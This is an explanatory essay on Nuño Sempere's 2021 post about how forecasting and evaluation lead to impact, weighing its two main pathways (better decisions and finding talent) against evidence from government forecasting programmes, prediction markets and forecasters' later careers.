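# Nuño Sempere's "Pathways to impact for forecasting and evaluation" (2021): its claims, its critics and the record since

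## What the post claims

Judgmental forecasting means giving probabilities for future events when data alone do not settle the answer, for example a 30% chance that a bill passes by June. Some websites, such as Metaculus, collect these probabilities from many people and score them once the outcome is known. In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and people can read a contract's price as a probability.

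*Pathways to impact for forecasting and evaluation* is about how a probability might lead someone to act differently, which it must do to be of any use. Nuño Sempere published the post on 25 November 2021 on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and put a copy on his own blog. The post takes two minutes to read and is built around two diagrams, one for forecasting and one for evaluation, by which Sempere means judging how valuable a project, grant or organisation is or has been.

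Sempere wrote the post as part of his job as a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit that the programmer Ozzie Gooen had started in 2019. An undated early statement of QURI's aims, *What we will do*, lists forecasting and evaluations among its research areas and starts from the premise that humanity's success over the next few hundred years will depend heavily on coordination and good decisions. QURI wrote that whether innovation would help with these "isn't clear, but there is promising evidence". In November 2021 the staff was, in Gooen's words, "just the two of us". By June 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given QURI over $650,000 and the Future Fund $200,000, according to the forum's topic page, *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute*.

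The post is a working paper by one of the two people at QURI, which was deciding what to do next. Sempere invited comments and wrote that they might change QURI's focus in the following year. He had already worked on both forecasting and evaluation that year, leading development of a search engine for forecasts and publishing evaluations of EA grants and organisations.

### Scores and theories of change

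Most arguments for forecasting rest on the fact that it can be scored. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Suppose she gives 70% to each of ten events, and seven of them happen. Her calibration on those ten is perfect. Her Brier score is the average squared gap between her probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

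(7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = (0.63 + 1.47) / 10 = 0.21

Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so 0.21 is only a little better than that. Suppose a colleague gave 90% to the seven events that happened and 10% to the three that did not. Each forecast is off by 0.1, so the colleague scores 0.01. Strictly, the colleague is worse calibrated than the first forecaster, since the events at 90% happened every time and those at 10% never did. But only the colleague could tell in advance which events would happen. People need that ability to choose between options, and good calibration does not guarantee it.

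A theory of change is an explicit account of the steps by which an activity should produce a good result, usually drawn as boxes joined by arrows. A pathway to impact is one causal chain within it. *Does this policy work here?* (Cartwright, Munro and Kelters, 2025), a guide to using evidence in policy, gives the example of a tax on sugary drinks, in which officials collect the tax, manufacturers raise their prices, retailers raise theirs, and consumers buy less.

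The chain is much harder to guess for a research organisation, and few had written theirs down. In *Do research organisations make theory of change diagrams?* (2020), forum member MichaelA looked for public examples, and by December of that year knew of six.

### The pathways

Sempere names two main pathways to impact for forecasting. In the first, a forecast reaches someone who has a choice to make and helps them make a better decision. This requires a forecast relevant to a decision that hasn't been made yet, and a decision-maker who would have chosen differently without the forecast.

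In the other main pathway, forecasting identifies people who are good at it, and they "go on to do valuable stuff in the world". This could work even if the forecasts themselves were useless. A question about a minor election serves as well as one about a pandemic, provided it separates good forecasters from bad ones and resolves soon enough. The pathway depends on forecasting skill carrying over to other work, and on the people it identifies not finding that work anyway. An organisation that believed mainly in this pathway would write different questions from one that believed mainly in the first.

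Sempere adds two secondary pathways to better judgement across a whole community. One is through legible forecasting expertise, meaning expertise that outsiders can recognise and check. The other is through individual forecasters, who improve the judgement of their own communities.

Sempere argues that evaluation works by finding criticisms or things to improve, and by making systematic what people had previously done by intuition. This leads to better execution of something people were going to do anyway, or to better prioritisation, because people learn to tell good options from poor ones. Suppose an evaluator finds that a charity's training course teaches its students very little. It would be better execution if the charity rewrote the course, and better prioritisation if a funder read the evaluation and moved the money elsewhere, which could happen even if the charity ignored the evaluation.

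Sempere leans towards the funder's route. He writes that influencing the money and labour that go into a project might matter more than offering criticism to improve its execution, since the hoped-for path from criticism to impact might not materialise in practice. He also accepts that evaluation can have no effect or do harm. His chief worry is that people will take noisy evaluations too seriously and defer too much to imperfect evaluators. He is less worried that the people concerned will be indifferent, at least within EA. He names no comparable harm from forecasting in the post.

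### How firmly he held it

The post opens with a statement of confidence: "Represents my views after thinking about this for a few days." Sempere bolded his guesses about the main pathways in the diagrams, so that a reader could reject the ranking and keep the rest. It is hard to deny that forecasting sometimes improves a decision or turns up a talented person. The claim that these two pathways matter more than the others is more substantial, and Sempere offers no argument for it beyond his own judgement.

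A minute after publishing, he added further diagrams in a comment and wrote that he was "significantly less satisfied with them". The one on software struck him as fairly abstract, so he drew a more concrete version for Metaforecast, the search engine he had led. QURI's *Introducing Metaforecast* (2021) explains that forecasts were scattered over many platforms, which asked similar questions in different words, and that this made the results far less useful to the public. Metaforecast, which took a few weeks to build, fetched current probabilities every day from more than ten platforms and put about 2,100 active questions behind one search box, some 1,200 of them from Metaculus. It rated each forecast's trustworthiness from one to five stars, using a rule that drew on volunteers' opinions of the platforms because there was no common track record.

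The remaining diagram was for QURI itself. Sempere described it as the sum of the pathways for QURI's work on forecasting, evaluations, research and software, perhaps adjusted for things like mentorship and helping with funding. Gooen called it "a good pass" but would have changed a few details.

In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (June 2026), Gooen announced that QURI would do no new research and would formally close Metaforecast, which had not worked for some time. This is weak evidence against the diagrams, since Gooen attributed the decision to tight computing budgets, a growing concern that powerful AI might arrive soon, and an offer to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind.

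### What such diagrams are for

Sempere thought most of the benefit went to the person drawing the diagrams, who has to think more clearly about the content. A second benefit was that outsiders could see and criticise QURI's assumptions. He also imagined that the diagrams might be used by other organisations, such as Metaculus, and by people thinking of commissioning an evaluation.

MichaelA's thread had already drawn out most of the arguments on both sides. Max Daniel thought nearly all organisations should plan explicitly, but he agreed with the adage that "plans are useless, planning is everything", meaning that planning is valuable mainly for its effect on the leaders' thinking. Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that studies wellbeing, gave the best concrete example. Drawing the diagram had been painful, but he thought that without it, members of the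 team would have had different plans in mind. It also led the institute to survey the people it hoped to influence and base its research agenda on their answers.

Lukas Gloor doubted that a small organisation gains much from writing down its paths to impact. If it has hired people for their ability to prioritise, he argued, they think about those paths every day, and a document that records their thinking will be too simple to be useful. MichaelA also quoted the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had pointed out elsewhere that the best explicit version of an idea can easily be "dumber than your real internal sense of it". In that case, following the diagram makes decisions worse, and publishing it misleads people about how the organisation decides.

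Gloor's doubt should apply especially strongly to QURI, which was very small in 2021. But Gooen commented on Sempere's post that the process had been useful for getting the two of them "on the same page". Gooen was Sempere's colleague, so he is not an independent source, but he was well placed to know whether the process had helped in this way.

Gooen was much less happy with the diagrams as a way of reaching other people. He found them messy, and would have cut the number of boxes by perhaps 30%, made everything flow from left to right, straightened the arrows and used a neater drawing program. His more serious complaint was that some of the choices about the exact causal paths felt "fairly ad-hoc, even though they make sense in isolation". He concluded that the diagrams could help a few people grasp the main factors but were difficult to use for winning broad agreement. These criticisms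 don't undermine Sempere's first purpose, but they do undermine the second, because outsiders who give up at a glance (Gooen said he would not blame them) won't read closely enough to criticise the assumptions.

This problem is common. Matt Lerner, who had worked with one of the largest American foundations, described in MichaelA's thread reports with page after page of tiny boxes and arrows, which were too complicated to take in but still too simple to capture the mechanism. He proposed a limit of about twenty boxes. Convergence Analysis, one of MichaelA's six, left the arrows out of its diagram, partly because there were too many to draw. This made the diagram cleaner but removed its causal claims.

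The comments on Sempere's post support Gooen's point. Nobody disputed the ranking in bold. Josh Morrison, who described himself as "very much not a visual person", was interested in institutions that would build reliable forecasts into their procedures. He could fit this idea only indirectly, under the boxes labelled "track record" and perhaps "model of the world". The sharpest objection was to a sentence about evaluation in the text.

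### Arrows without numbers

The post's text gives no probabilities or sizes for any of the arrows, and this limits what a reader can conclude. The expected value of a pathway is the value of its end result multiplied by the chance that every step succeeds:

expected value = V × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance that a step goes through, given that the earlier ones did. Some invented numbers show how much hangs on this. Say there is a 50% chance that a decision-maker reads a forecast, a 20% chance that it then changes the decision, and a 70% chance that the change is for the better. The pathway succeeds 7% of the time. Say also that a tournament has a 60% chance of picking out an able person, a 30% chance that nobody else would have found that person, and a 40% chance that valuable work follows. That comes to 7.2%. The two pathways are level, and a modest revision to any one figure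 puts either of them ahead. The boxes and arrows look the same throughout.

Cartwright and colleagues offer the rule that a theory of change is no stronger than its weakest link, which can be applied without figures. The rule is sound, but it gives only an upper limit, because a long chain is less likely to succeed than its weakest step. In the first chain above, the weakest step has a 20% chance of success, and the whole chain has about a third of that. A diagram with many boxes tends to hide this difference.

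They have a reason to do without numbers, since people very often lack good grounds for the probabilities. That is a fair defence for a social worker or a tax official, but a more awkward one for an institute with "quantified uncertainty" in its name, especially as Sempere had published an estimate of the value of Metaculus questions only a month earlier. Rough ranges on the bold arrows would have given critics specific estimates to dispute. But Sempere may not have had time to produce them in several days of thinking, and a made-up figure can give a guess more authority than it deserves.

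Bare arrows also don't explain how one event leads to the next, and numbers alone would not fix this. Davies (2018), in *Representing Theories of Change*, argues that poor description of the connections between events is a widespread fault in these diagrams. Cartwright and colleagues describe each step more fully by listing the conditions it depends on, which they call support factors. For example, a higher price reduces sales of sugary drinks only if consumers notice it and mind it enough to outweigh the pleasure of the drink. They also look for whatever could weaken or block a step. In the case behind their example, manufacturers found cheaper ways to make the drinks and so had less need to raise prices.

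The arrow from forecasts to decisions needs the same treatment. The forecast has to arrive before the decision and address a question that the decision depends on, and the decision-maker must have a reason to trust it and the freedom to act on it. Forecasts from someone with an excellent Brier score may meet none of these conditions. The post handles unwanted effects better. Michael Bamberger, commenting on Davies's paper, criticised many theories of change for describing only how a programme will succeed, and that criticism does not apply, at least, to Sempere's discussion of evaluation.

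Even a bare diagram lets two people find the step they disagree on. Someone who thinks officials never read forecasts can reject one arrow and still believe in the search for talent. But the ranking in bold is a claim about relative size, and the only way to check it is to look at how often each step has worked and how much it achieved when it did.

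## Forecasts that change decisions

In Sempere's first main pathway, forecasts improve decisions. The pathway has five premises: the forecast is accurate, it covers something that matters to the decision, the decision-maker sees and trusts it, she chooses differently because of it, and her new choice is better. If she never sees the forecast or ignores it, the effort of making it is wasted. If it is wrong and she acts on it, she may end up worse off than she would have been without it.

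### What a forecast is worth

Suppose a decision-maker has two options. Option A is worth 10 if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't, while option B is worth 4 either way. If she thinks the event has a 30% chance of happening, A has an expected value of 3, so she takes B. The two options have equal expected value at 40%, so a forecast changes her decision only if it raises her estimate above that. If a forecast raises her estimate to 35%, A's expected value is 3.5 and she still takes B. If it raises her estimate to 60%, A's expected value is 6, so she switches to A and gains 2 in expectation.

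Before the forecast arrives she doesn't know what it will be. Say there is a 1/3 chance that it will be 60% and a 2/3 chance that it will be 15%, which averages out at the 30% she started with. Only the high forecast would change her choice, so in advance the forecast is worth

1/3 × (6 − 4) + 2/3 × 0 ≈ 0.67

If she acts on such forecasts only one time in ten, that falls to about 0.07. Greater accuracy would not make up for this. A perfect forecast would be worth 1.8, since three times in ten it would lead her to collect 10 instead of 4, but only 0.18 if she acted on it one time in ten. She would do slightly better with the imperfect forecast if she acted on it three times in ten. The forecasts also have to be well calibrated. If events given a 60% chance happen only 30% of the time, A is really worth 3 and every switch to it loses 1.

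*Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?* (Emrik, 2022) applied this kind of reasoning to a prize of up to $1.5 million that the Future Fund, an EA funder, had offered for work that changed its probabilities about AI. Emrik argued that further forecasting is wasted if a funder's estimates already favour direct work on AI safety and no likely evidence would change that. The forecaster Misha Yagudin replied that new estimates might well change this funder's decisions, since a high enough probability of catastrophe could lead it to spend almost exclusively on AI. Emrik agreed that such particulars would usually outweigh the general argument.

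Small improvements in precision rarely move a forecast across the threshold where a decision would change. In the comments on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a 2026 forum post, a grant investigator at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, said they knew of no consequential institution that could usefully respond differently to 63% and 65%. In the example, both probabilities lead to A.

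### Accuracy

Accuracy is the best supported of the five premises. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) recounts the history of two large trials of crowd forecasting that the US intelligence agencies paid for from 2010. One was a prediction market on the agencies' classified network, where about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts, trading in points to avoid conflicts of interest. The market was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. The other was a tournament between research teams, each with its own way of combining people's stated probabilities. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained its forecasters, put them in teams and gave extra weight to the forecasts of the best, the "superforecasters". The tournament's forecasts were even more accurate than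 the classified market's.

A later study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covered about a million resolved questions on four platforms. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The main result concerns only calibration. The bias is more worrying because decision-makers have the most to lose in those areas.

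Forecasters have been weak at predicting progress in AI. Josh Rosenberg runs the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which he and Tetlock founded with others to study forecasting and gather expert forecasts. In the same 2026 discussion, he admitted that typical experts and superforecasters had "underwhelmed" him on AI capabilities, which they often underestimated. He thought the mistake was worth documenting, but said it would help much more if FRI could identify which experts to trust.

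### Questions worth answering

Eli Lifland, who had been forecasting on Metaculus since March 2020, argued in 2021 that crowd forecasts often weren't useful because of the questions asked. He had seen organisations that wanted to use crowd forecasts but didn't get useful ones, so he doubted that unwilling decision-makers were the main obstacle within EA. He named three bottlenecks: writing questions that matter, getting forecasters to spend time on them, and getting forecasters to collaborate.

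His own behaviour illustrated the last two. The Metaculus leaderboard rewarded spending a little time on many questions, so he spent several months forecasting everything due to resolve within a year and a half. When he explained his reasoning, other people moved towards his number and he lost his advantage, which gave him a reason to keep quiet. A well-funded tournament on AI progress drew only 25 to 35 forecasters per question and hardly any comments. When the organisers began to require three comments from each forecaster, most wrote something brief and uninformative.

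The low turnout probably did little damage. A researcher who studies forecasts in the social sciences pointed out in the 2026 discussion that even five forecasts capture much of the benefit of a crowd. Lifland's more serious complaint was that forecasters put in too little effort. Some of these questions needed days of reading, and he suspected that most people were skimming and then adjusting the existing crowd forecast a little.

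One of his remedies was to start from a disagreement. If one person expects transformative AI around 2030 and another expects it after 2100, forecasters can look for the earliest event on which the two would give different odds. The outcome would be evidence about whose worldview to trust, decades before 2100. This is a good way to find informative questions, but the forecasts will change a decision only if someone's choice depends on who is right.

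Lifland listed some possible successes, all from the COVID-19 pandemic. El Paso's government reportedly found Metaculus predictions useful, and a Metaculus tournament supported the Virginia Department of Health. The federal Centers for Disease Control also received forecasts, but he didn't know whether they had affected anything there.

Metaculus is still running. In late 2026 Metaculus (2026) was offering $5,000 in prizes for its autumn cup, and selling private forecasting sites, tournaments and the services of its professional forecasters. Its 2025 announcements included a policy contest with the research organisation RAND and a report on the funding of American science agencies. It also runs contests for AI forecasters, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported a statistical tie between ten of its professionals and the ten best bots. Paying clients are some evidence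 that Metaculus now works on questions that somebody wants answered. Lifland's complaint persists on the public site. One user wrote in the 2026 discussion that they had posted questions there because they wanted answers, but tended not to update on the results because so few people had forecast.

Many decisions also call for conditional forecasts, which are hard to score. In the example above, the choice between A and B had no effect on the event. But a government considering a new safeguard needs to know the chance of an accident with the safeguard and the chance without it. Whichever it chooses, the other probability can never be checked against an outcome. Rosenberg wrote that conditional forecasts were often the most helpful to decision-makers, and that prediction markets had no good way to collect them. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) put them first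 among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters, which by then equalled or beat the best people on ordinary questions.

### Governments

In 2021, a commenter called MaxRa asked Sempere whether changing the culture of government might be part of forecasting's impact. MaxRa hoped that the success of Metaculus would motivate public institutions to make probabilistic predictions about important projects. Sempere was "fairly skeptical" about national governments. He wrote that people had been trying things like this in the United States since at least 1964 and had mostly failed.

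That year Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, argued for attaching odds to the language of intelligence reports. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) begins with an officer briefing on aerial photographs. The officer gives a runway's measured length, then judges that the airfield is "almost certainly" military, and then describes what might "possibly" happen to it later. Analysts who agreed on such words could have different odds in mind, so Kent wanted them to use a few set expressions, each tied to a range of probabilities. In a later note above the essay, the CIA conceded that his efforts to quantify these judgements "did not prevail".

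The Defense Intelligence Agency also experimented with numerical probabilities in 1976. In the early 2000s, the economist Robin Hanson promoted a government-backed market on geopolitical events, which was cancelled amid public controversy. Part of what Kent wanted came much later, when glossaries of probability terms became routine in major intelligence estimates after 2007.

The classified prediction market is the most informative case, because it was accurate and the people who could have used it worked in the same agencies. One of the officials whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that finished intelligence reports had cited it 10 to 20 times in total, or once or twice a year. The National Intelligence Council took over the market for a time, then returned it to the research agency that had helped launch it. That agency's leaders decided that running a mature system was not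 their job, and the funding ran out in 2020. The tournament's training material circulated among analysts, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to put its forecasts into a finished report.

Citations are a crude measure, since an analyst can reconsider a judgement after seeing a market price and not cite it, but the interviews support the same conclusion. Of 25 national security professionals, 60% gave answers related to bureaucratic politics, such as analysts' fear of losing influence or of having their errors counted against them. Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities came up in 56% of the interviews, and ignorance of how accurate the platforms were in 48%. Only 8% touched on difficulty of use or the opacity of the method. These percentages are less reliable than they look, because Samotin and colleagues had asked how to make new forecasting programmes last, and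 then sorted the answers under five explanations chosen beforehand. They also found many of their interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, and Horowitz had himself been an investigator on the Good Judgment Project. People who already believed in forecasting may have been quick to blame bureaucratic politics for its lack of use.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported in 2021 that nearly all of the US government's forecasting programmes had ended during the first Trump administration despite promising results. Some had run their course, and others had lost the support of officials.

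The most prominent attempt since then has also closed. It began as Foretell at Georgetown University, moved to the University of Maryland as INFER, and became the RAND Forecasting Initiative in 2024. RAND (2024) aimed to make it the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on critical US government policy questions, and RAND (2025) repeated that aim in May 2025. By late 2026 the site was a read-only archive. RAND reports that 3,433 people submitted 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions over the programme's whole history. They also wrote 183,752 rationales, about nine for every ten forecasts, so the programme seems to have largely overcome the lack of written reasoning that bothered Lifland. RAND says the forecasts informed its research and policy analysis, but the archive, which includes the questions and accuracy rankings, has no list of decisions that the forecasts changed.

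RAND gave no reason when it announced the closure, so we can't assume that indifferent officials caused it. Still, Sempere's pessimism about Washington has held up well. RAND researchers have meanwhile settled on a more modest aim. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents forecasting as a supplement to analysts' existing methods, which should at least make it less threatening to them.

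### Deciding in advance to obey

In the comments on Sempere's post, Josh Morrison suggested that once a forecasting system had a good enough record, an institution could write it into its rules, so that using its forecasts would not depend on an official's mood. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could authorise any drug that a reliable forecaster gave more than a 95% chance of being licensed, or of meeting some factual test such as efficacy. Parties to a contract could similarly use forecasters in arbitration.

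This approach is attractive because trust has to be won only once, when the institution adopts the rule. Morrison himself saw the main difficulty, which is that a forecast tied to an important outcome might become contaminated and gamed. A company whose drug stood at 94% would have a strong incentive to raise the forecast by a point or two, because under the rule such a small difference could change the decision.

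His two versions also have different weaknesses. If forecasters predict whether a drug will be licensed, and a high forecast itself secures the licence, they are partly predicting one another and can all be right about a useless drug. Efficacy is a better target, but the FDA would then have to make sure that trials continued after approval, or nobody would learn whether the 95% forecast was justified.

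### Claims of influence

The best evidence that forecasts have changed decisions comes from the organisations that produce them, and much of it is confidential. Rosenberg wrote in the 2026 discussion that FRI had informed decisions on AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company will adopt as its models become more capable. He said it had also advised senior US national security officials. He could share few details, so outsiders can't tell what these people would have done without the forecasts.

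The one public example he gave was FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various catastrophes and debated their differences. They predicted that AI systems would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. Progress on those benchmarks also had little to do with why the participants disagreed about AI's effects. According to Rosenberg, these findings partly inspired Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to invite proposals for better benchmarks, and the funder cited the tournament in its public write-up.

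In this case, a forecast met the premises up to and including the fourth, as one influence among several. But the funder was also a major backer of forecasting, so it was unusually receptive to the forecast. Nobody has shown that spending the money on benchmarks did more good than spending it elsewhere would have done.

A staff member at the Swift Centre, a British group that applies forecasting to clients' decisions, wrote in the same discussion that it had worked with leading AI companies and was advising a UK minister's team on a central piece of policy. He was also about to go on secondment to one of the country's most influential decision-making committees. He gave no example of a decision that had changed. Most of the centre's earnings came from organisations that wanted forecasts for their own decisions. Paying clients presumably intend to consider the forecasts, whereas the classified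 market had no guarantee of attention.

Influencing decisions is only good if the forecasts are accurate. One critic of FRI argued that its advice might have made the companies' policies worse, because the superforecasters in its tournament had put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1% or less, which the critic thought absurdly low. Rosenberg answered that FRI's work with the companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tended to agree. His correction about the subject of the advice is fair, but both groups could still be wrong about those risks, and he had already said that both often underestimated AI progress.

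The critic's argument also needs to compare the forecasts with what their users believed beforehand. A forecast that is too low can still improve a decision if the official had been assuming an even lower figure. The same forecast would do harm at a company whose staff had been closer to the truth before they deferred to the forecasters. Since the advice is secret, outsiders can't tell which happened.

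Even where a forecast's effect is public, people disagree about whether it was good. One participant in the 2026 discussion credited forecasts of how hard it would be to grow meat from cells with moving millions of dollars to better options, such as campaigns against cages for hens. Another doubted that the forecasts had moved people in the right direction. A researcher in the discussion was planning a randomised trial, which could at least establish whether forecasts change choices.

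The grant investigator at Founders Pledge suggested that the forecast may matter less than the work of making it. He had looked into a grant to start a forecasting practice at an international security think tank. Almost everyone he spoke to treated good forecasts as a by-product of useful habits, such as breaking an argument into parts and bringing disagreements into the open. If they are right, an organisation can make better decisions even if nobody acts on the forecast. To get this benefit, it would have to make its own forecasts rather than read them on a website.

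### Reaching users, and the pull of the casino

Sempere hoped another programmer would build "a superior version" of Metaforecast, QURI's defunct search engine for forecasts, but nobody had by April 2026.

In October 2025, Sempere wrote in his long-running forum thread, *NunoSempere's Quick takes*, that people in and around EA who built forecasting tools often neglected distribution, the work of getting a product to its users. He thought they would probably fail because too few people would use the tools to justify the effort of making them. Asked for examples, he named two of QURI's tools. Gooen said that this felt "highly targeted" and explained that he was trying to do the programming, administration and outreach almost alone.

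Better marketing may not be enough. *bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, argues that forecasts don't automatically lead to action, and that the forecasting community has responded to weak demand by making its product more complex. The classified market supports this view, since its intended users had access to it but seldom cited it.

Prediction markets have many users. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, wrote that 2026 was the year they went from an obscure hobby to a multi-billion-dollar industry. But one complaint in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* is that much of the trading is on things like basketball players' statistics and the price of bitcoin over the next five minutes. Several commenters added that the markets were spreading gambling, along with the addiction and debt it brings.

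Sempere had praised prediction markets' accuracy, and after the 2024 US election he wrote that Polymarket, one of the largest, had processed the results faster than established institutions. But in the April 2026 edition of his newsletter, *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, he complained that these markets are hard to connect to real decisions and so "may fall into the temptation of becoming a casino". He contrasted the front page of Kalshi, another large market, with Hanson's old idea of "fire the CEO" markets, in which traders would estimate a company's share price if the board dismissed its chief executive and if it didn't. The board could then compare the two prices. This comparison could mislead the board, because companies tend to dismiss chief executives when they are in trouble, so the price given a dismissal could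 be low even if dismissal would help.

Sempere had become more interested in ordinary shares and had begun buying small stakes in his friends' businesses. An investor who thinks a founder will succeed can buy part of the company, and the money helps the founder succeed, so the bet is tied to a decision from the start.

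## Finding good forecasters and improving a community's judgement

Sempere's second main pathway, the search for talented people, can succeed even if no official reads a forecast, so the failures in Washington don't count against it. But it works only if scores separate skill from luck, forecasting skill carries over to other work, and the people it finds get opportunities they would otherwise have lacked.

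### Skill and luck

Suppose 1,000 people guess at random on 10 yes-or-no questions. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right, so the chance that somebody does is

1 − (1 − 1/2¹⁰)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 62%

On 20 questions it is about 0.1%.

Now suppose ten of the 1,000 are skilled and get each question right 70% of the time. On 10 questions, the skilled ten would produce 0.28 perfect scores on average and the guessers 0.97, so someone with a perfect score has only about a 23% chance of being skilled. On 20 questions, that chance rises to about 89%. Perfect scores would be so rare on 20 questions that an organiser would have to look at the highest scores instead, but the longer test would still be better at distinguishing skill from luck.

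Skill is harder to judge in real tournaments. Questions overlap, so ten about the same election may provide little more evidence than one. Entrants also give probabilities, so a reckless forecaster who assigns high probabilities to unlikely events can outscore a careful one if a few of those events happen.

Longer contests seem to identify skilled forecasters. In early 2026, Metaculus compared ten of its professional forecasters, the "Pros", with 173 bots on 99 questions, and nine of the ten outscored every bot. Metaculus warned that when so many are compared, luck can rank individuals too high or too low. Still, nine such results would be surprising if the Pros owed their reputations to luck, although the comparison included no ordinary human forecasters.

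### Answering questions and asking them

In the comments on Sempere's post, MaxRa asked how much the skill of forecasting on given questions differs from the skill of creating new ones. MaxRa was increasingly impressed by people who asked important questions that MaxRa "wouldn't even have thought about". Sempere replied that the skills seemed similar, since both draw on the ability to orient oneself in a new domain. He suggested that experts, even if poorly calibrated, could also write questions for forecasters to answer, but added that he hadn't thought much about it.

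That division of labour works for producing forecasts, but it weakens the case for tournaments as a way to find talent. A researcher or grantmaker has to decide what to look into, but a tournament's organisers have already done this for the entrants. The essay *bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* goes further, arguing that forecasting is good at testing hypotheses and that expecting it to generate them is a category error.

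In *Potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm future*, Zhang (2022) proposed using large tournaments to train and vet people. Zhang "somewhat" shared the common hypothesis that great short-range forecasters are more likely to be great at other things, such as long-range forecasting, evaluative research or grantmaking.

There is some evidence that forecasting skill carries over between subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, from a tournament of 169 people. The superforecasters, who are generalists, were about as accurate overall as the specialists in pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI. But the questions tested only forecasting, so a funder can't tell from them whether a superforecaster would choose good grants.

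Lifland's career is a more interesting test, because he changed his mind about which work was valuable. After years on forecasting platforms, he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and then rapidly become more capable. In 2026 he wrote that he was "much more excited about" such work than about tournament-style forecasting. He said he had switched because he valued deep thinking and new frameworks above particular numbers. But he expected tournament methods to become more useful for AI as the most important events drew nearer, because answering the questions would then take shorter chains of reasoning.

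So a successful forecaster went on to do influential work, as the pathway predicts. But he says the work's main value was in something that tournaments don't score.

The scenario did contain checkable predictions. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while the company's valuation was behind the predicted pace. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete had grown at 1.04 times the pace in a central version of the project's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the originally published graph, which contained an error.

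Critics also objected to the date in the title. By publication, Lifland's median forecast was 2031 and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's was 2028. Lifland, posting as elifland, explained that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they started. He thought it fair to build a scenario around the most likely year if the authors were open about it. Readers who remember only the title will still have an earlier date in mind than either author's median.

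### The people it found

In 2026, one defender of forecasting gave a list of successes. Joel Becker, once the top trader on the prediction platform Manifold, joined METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and ran well-known studies of how much AI helps people with their work. Lifland helped write *AI 2027*. Peter Wildeford started Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and later moved to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

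Sempere belongs on the list too. He forecasts with Samotsvety, a team that won a competition on Foretell with a relative Brier score about twice as good as the next team's. After working at QURI, he set up a consultancy that made estimates for clients facing big decisions, and used its profits to start Sentinel, which watches for large-scale risks. Sentinel's staff search millions of news items for warning signs and discuss them with its forecasters. In an April 2026 roundup, Sempere (2026) reported that the forecasters put a 14% chance on a cyberattack or campaign causing over $15 billion in damage within a year, with individual estimates ranging from 5% to 25%.

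These are impressive careers, but the list came from looking for successful people who had also forecast, so it leaves out good forecasters who did nothing notable afterwards and able people who did similar work without entering a tournament. Someone intelligent and interested in AI could both score highly and get a job at METR, even if nobody at METR looked at the score.

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, written by a former number one on Manifold, asks whether anyone had given these people opportunities because of their forecasting. The writer suspected a selection effect. Sempere's history shows why this is hard to settle. He had helped to run a summer programme on rationality since 2017, and was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in the summer of 2020. He might have found similar work without Foretell, though his forecasting record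 may well have helped the consultancy win clients.

The best answer to the critic came from a lawyer, who wrote that he could never have become involved with Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, if he had not been one of the best forecasters on Metaculus. He went on to co-write a report on how fast robot production could grow. The critic objected that this was a forecasting job, and the lawyer replied that most of the report was research and data collection. Unlike the more famous examples, his testimony addresses the premise the argument was missing, that the forecaster would not otherwise have had the opportunity.

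He also mentioned a Metaculus contest run with the investment firm Bridgewater. Some top students had won internships, but he didn't know whether their scores had mattered. A contest like this could provide a much better test than a list of careers. If the firm interviewed everyone above a certain rank, researchers could compare the people just above that rank with those just below it. Their ability would be nearly the same, so any later difference in their careers would probably come from the interviews.

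Even then, someone would have to judge the work. Some top forecasters have gone to hedge funds, and another participant doubted that forecasting particularly helps people trying to do good. The critic granted that forecasting was an acceptable way to find talent, but thought few people had used it for that.

### When to defer

Sempere's secondary pathways concern a whole community's judgement. Misha Yagudin described one effect in a comment on the post. After about six months of forecasting on two platforms, he wondered why so many others were so bad at it when he was doing nothing "notably high-effort". The experience made him much less deferential to community consensus, which he considered a significant personal benefit.

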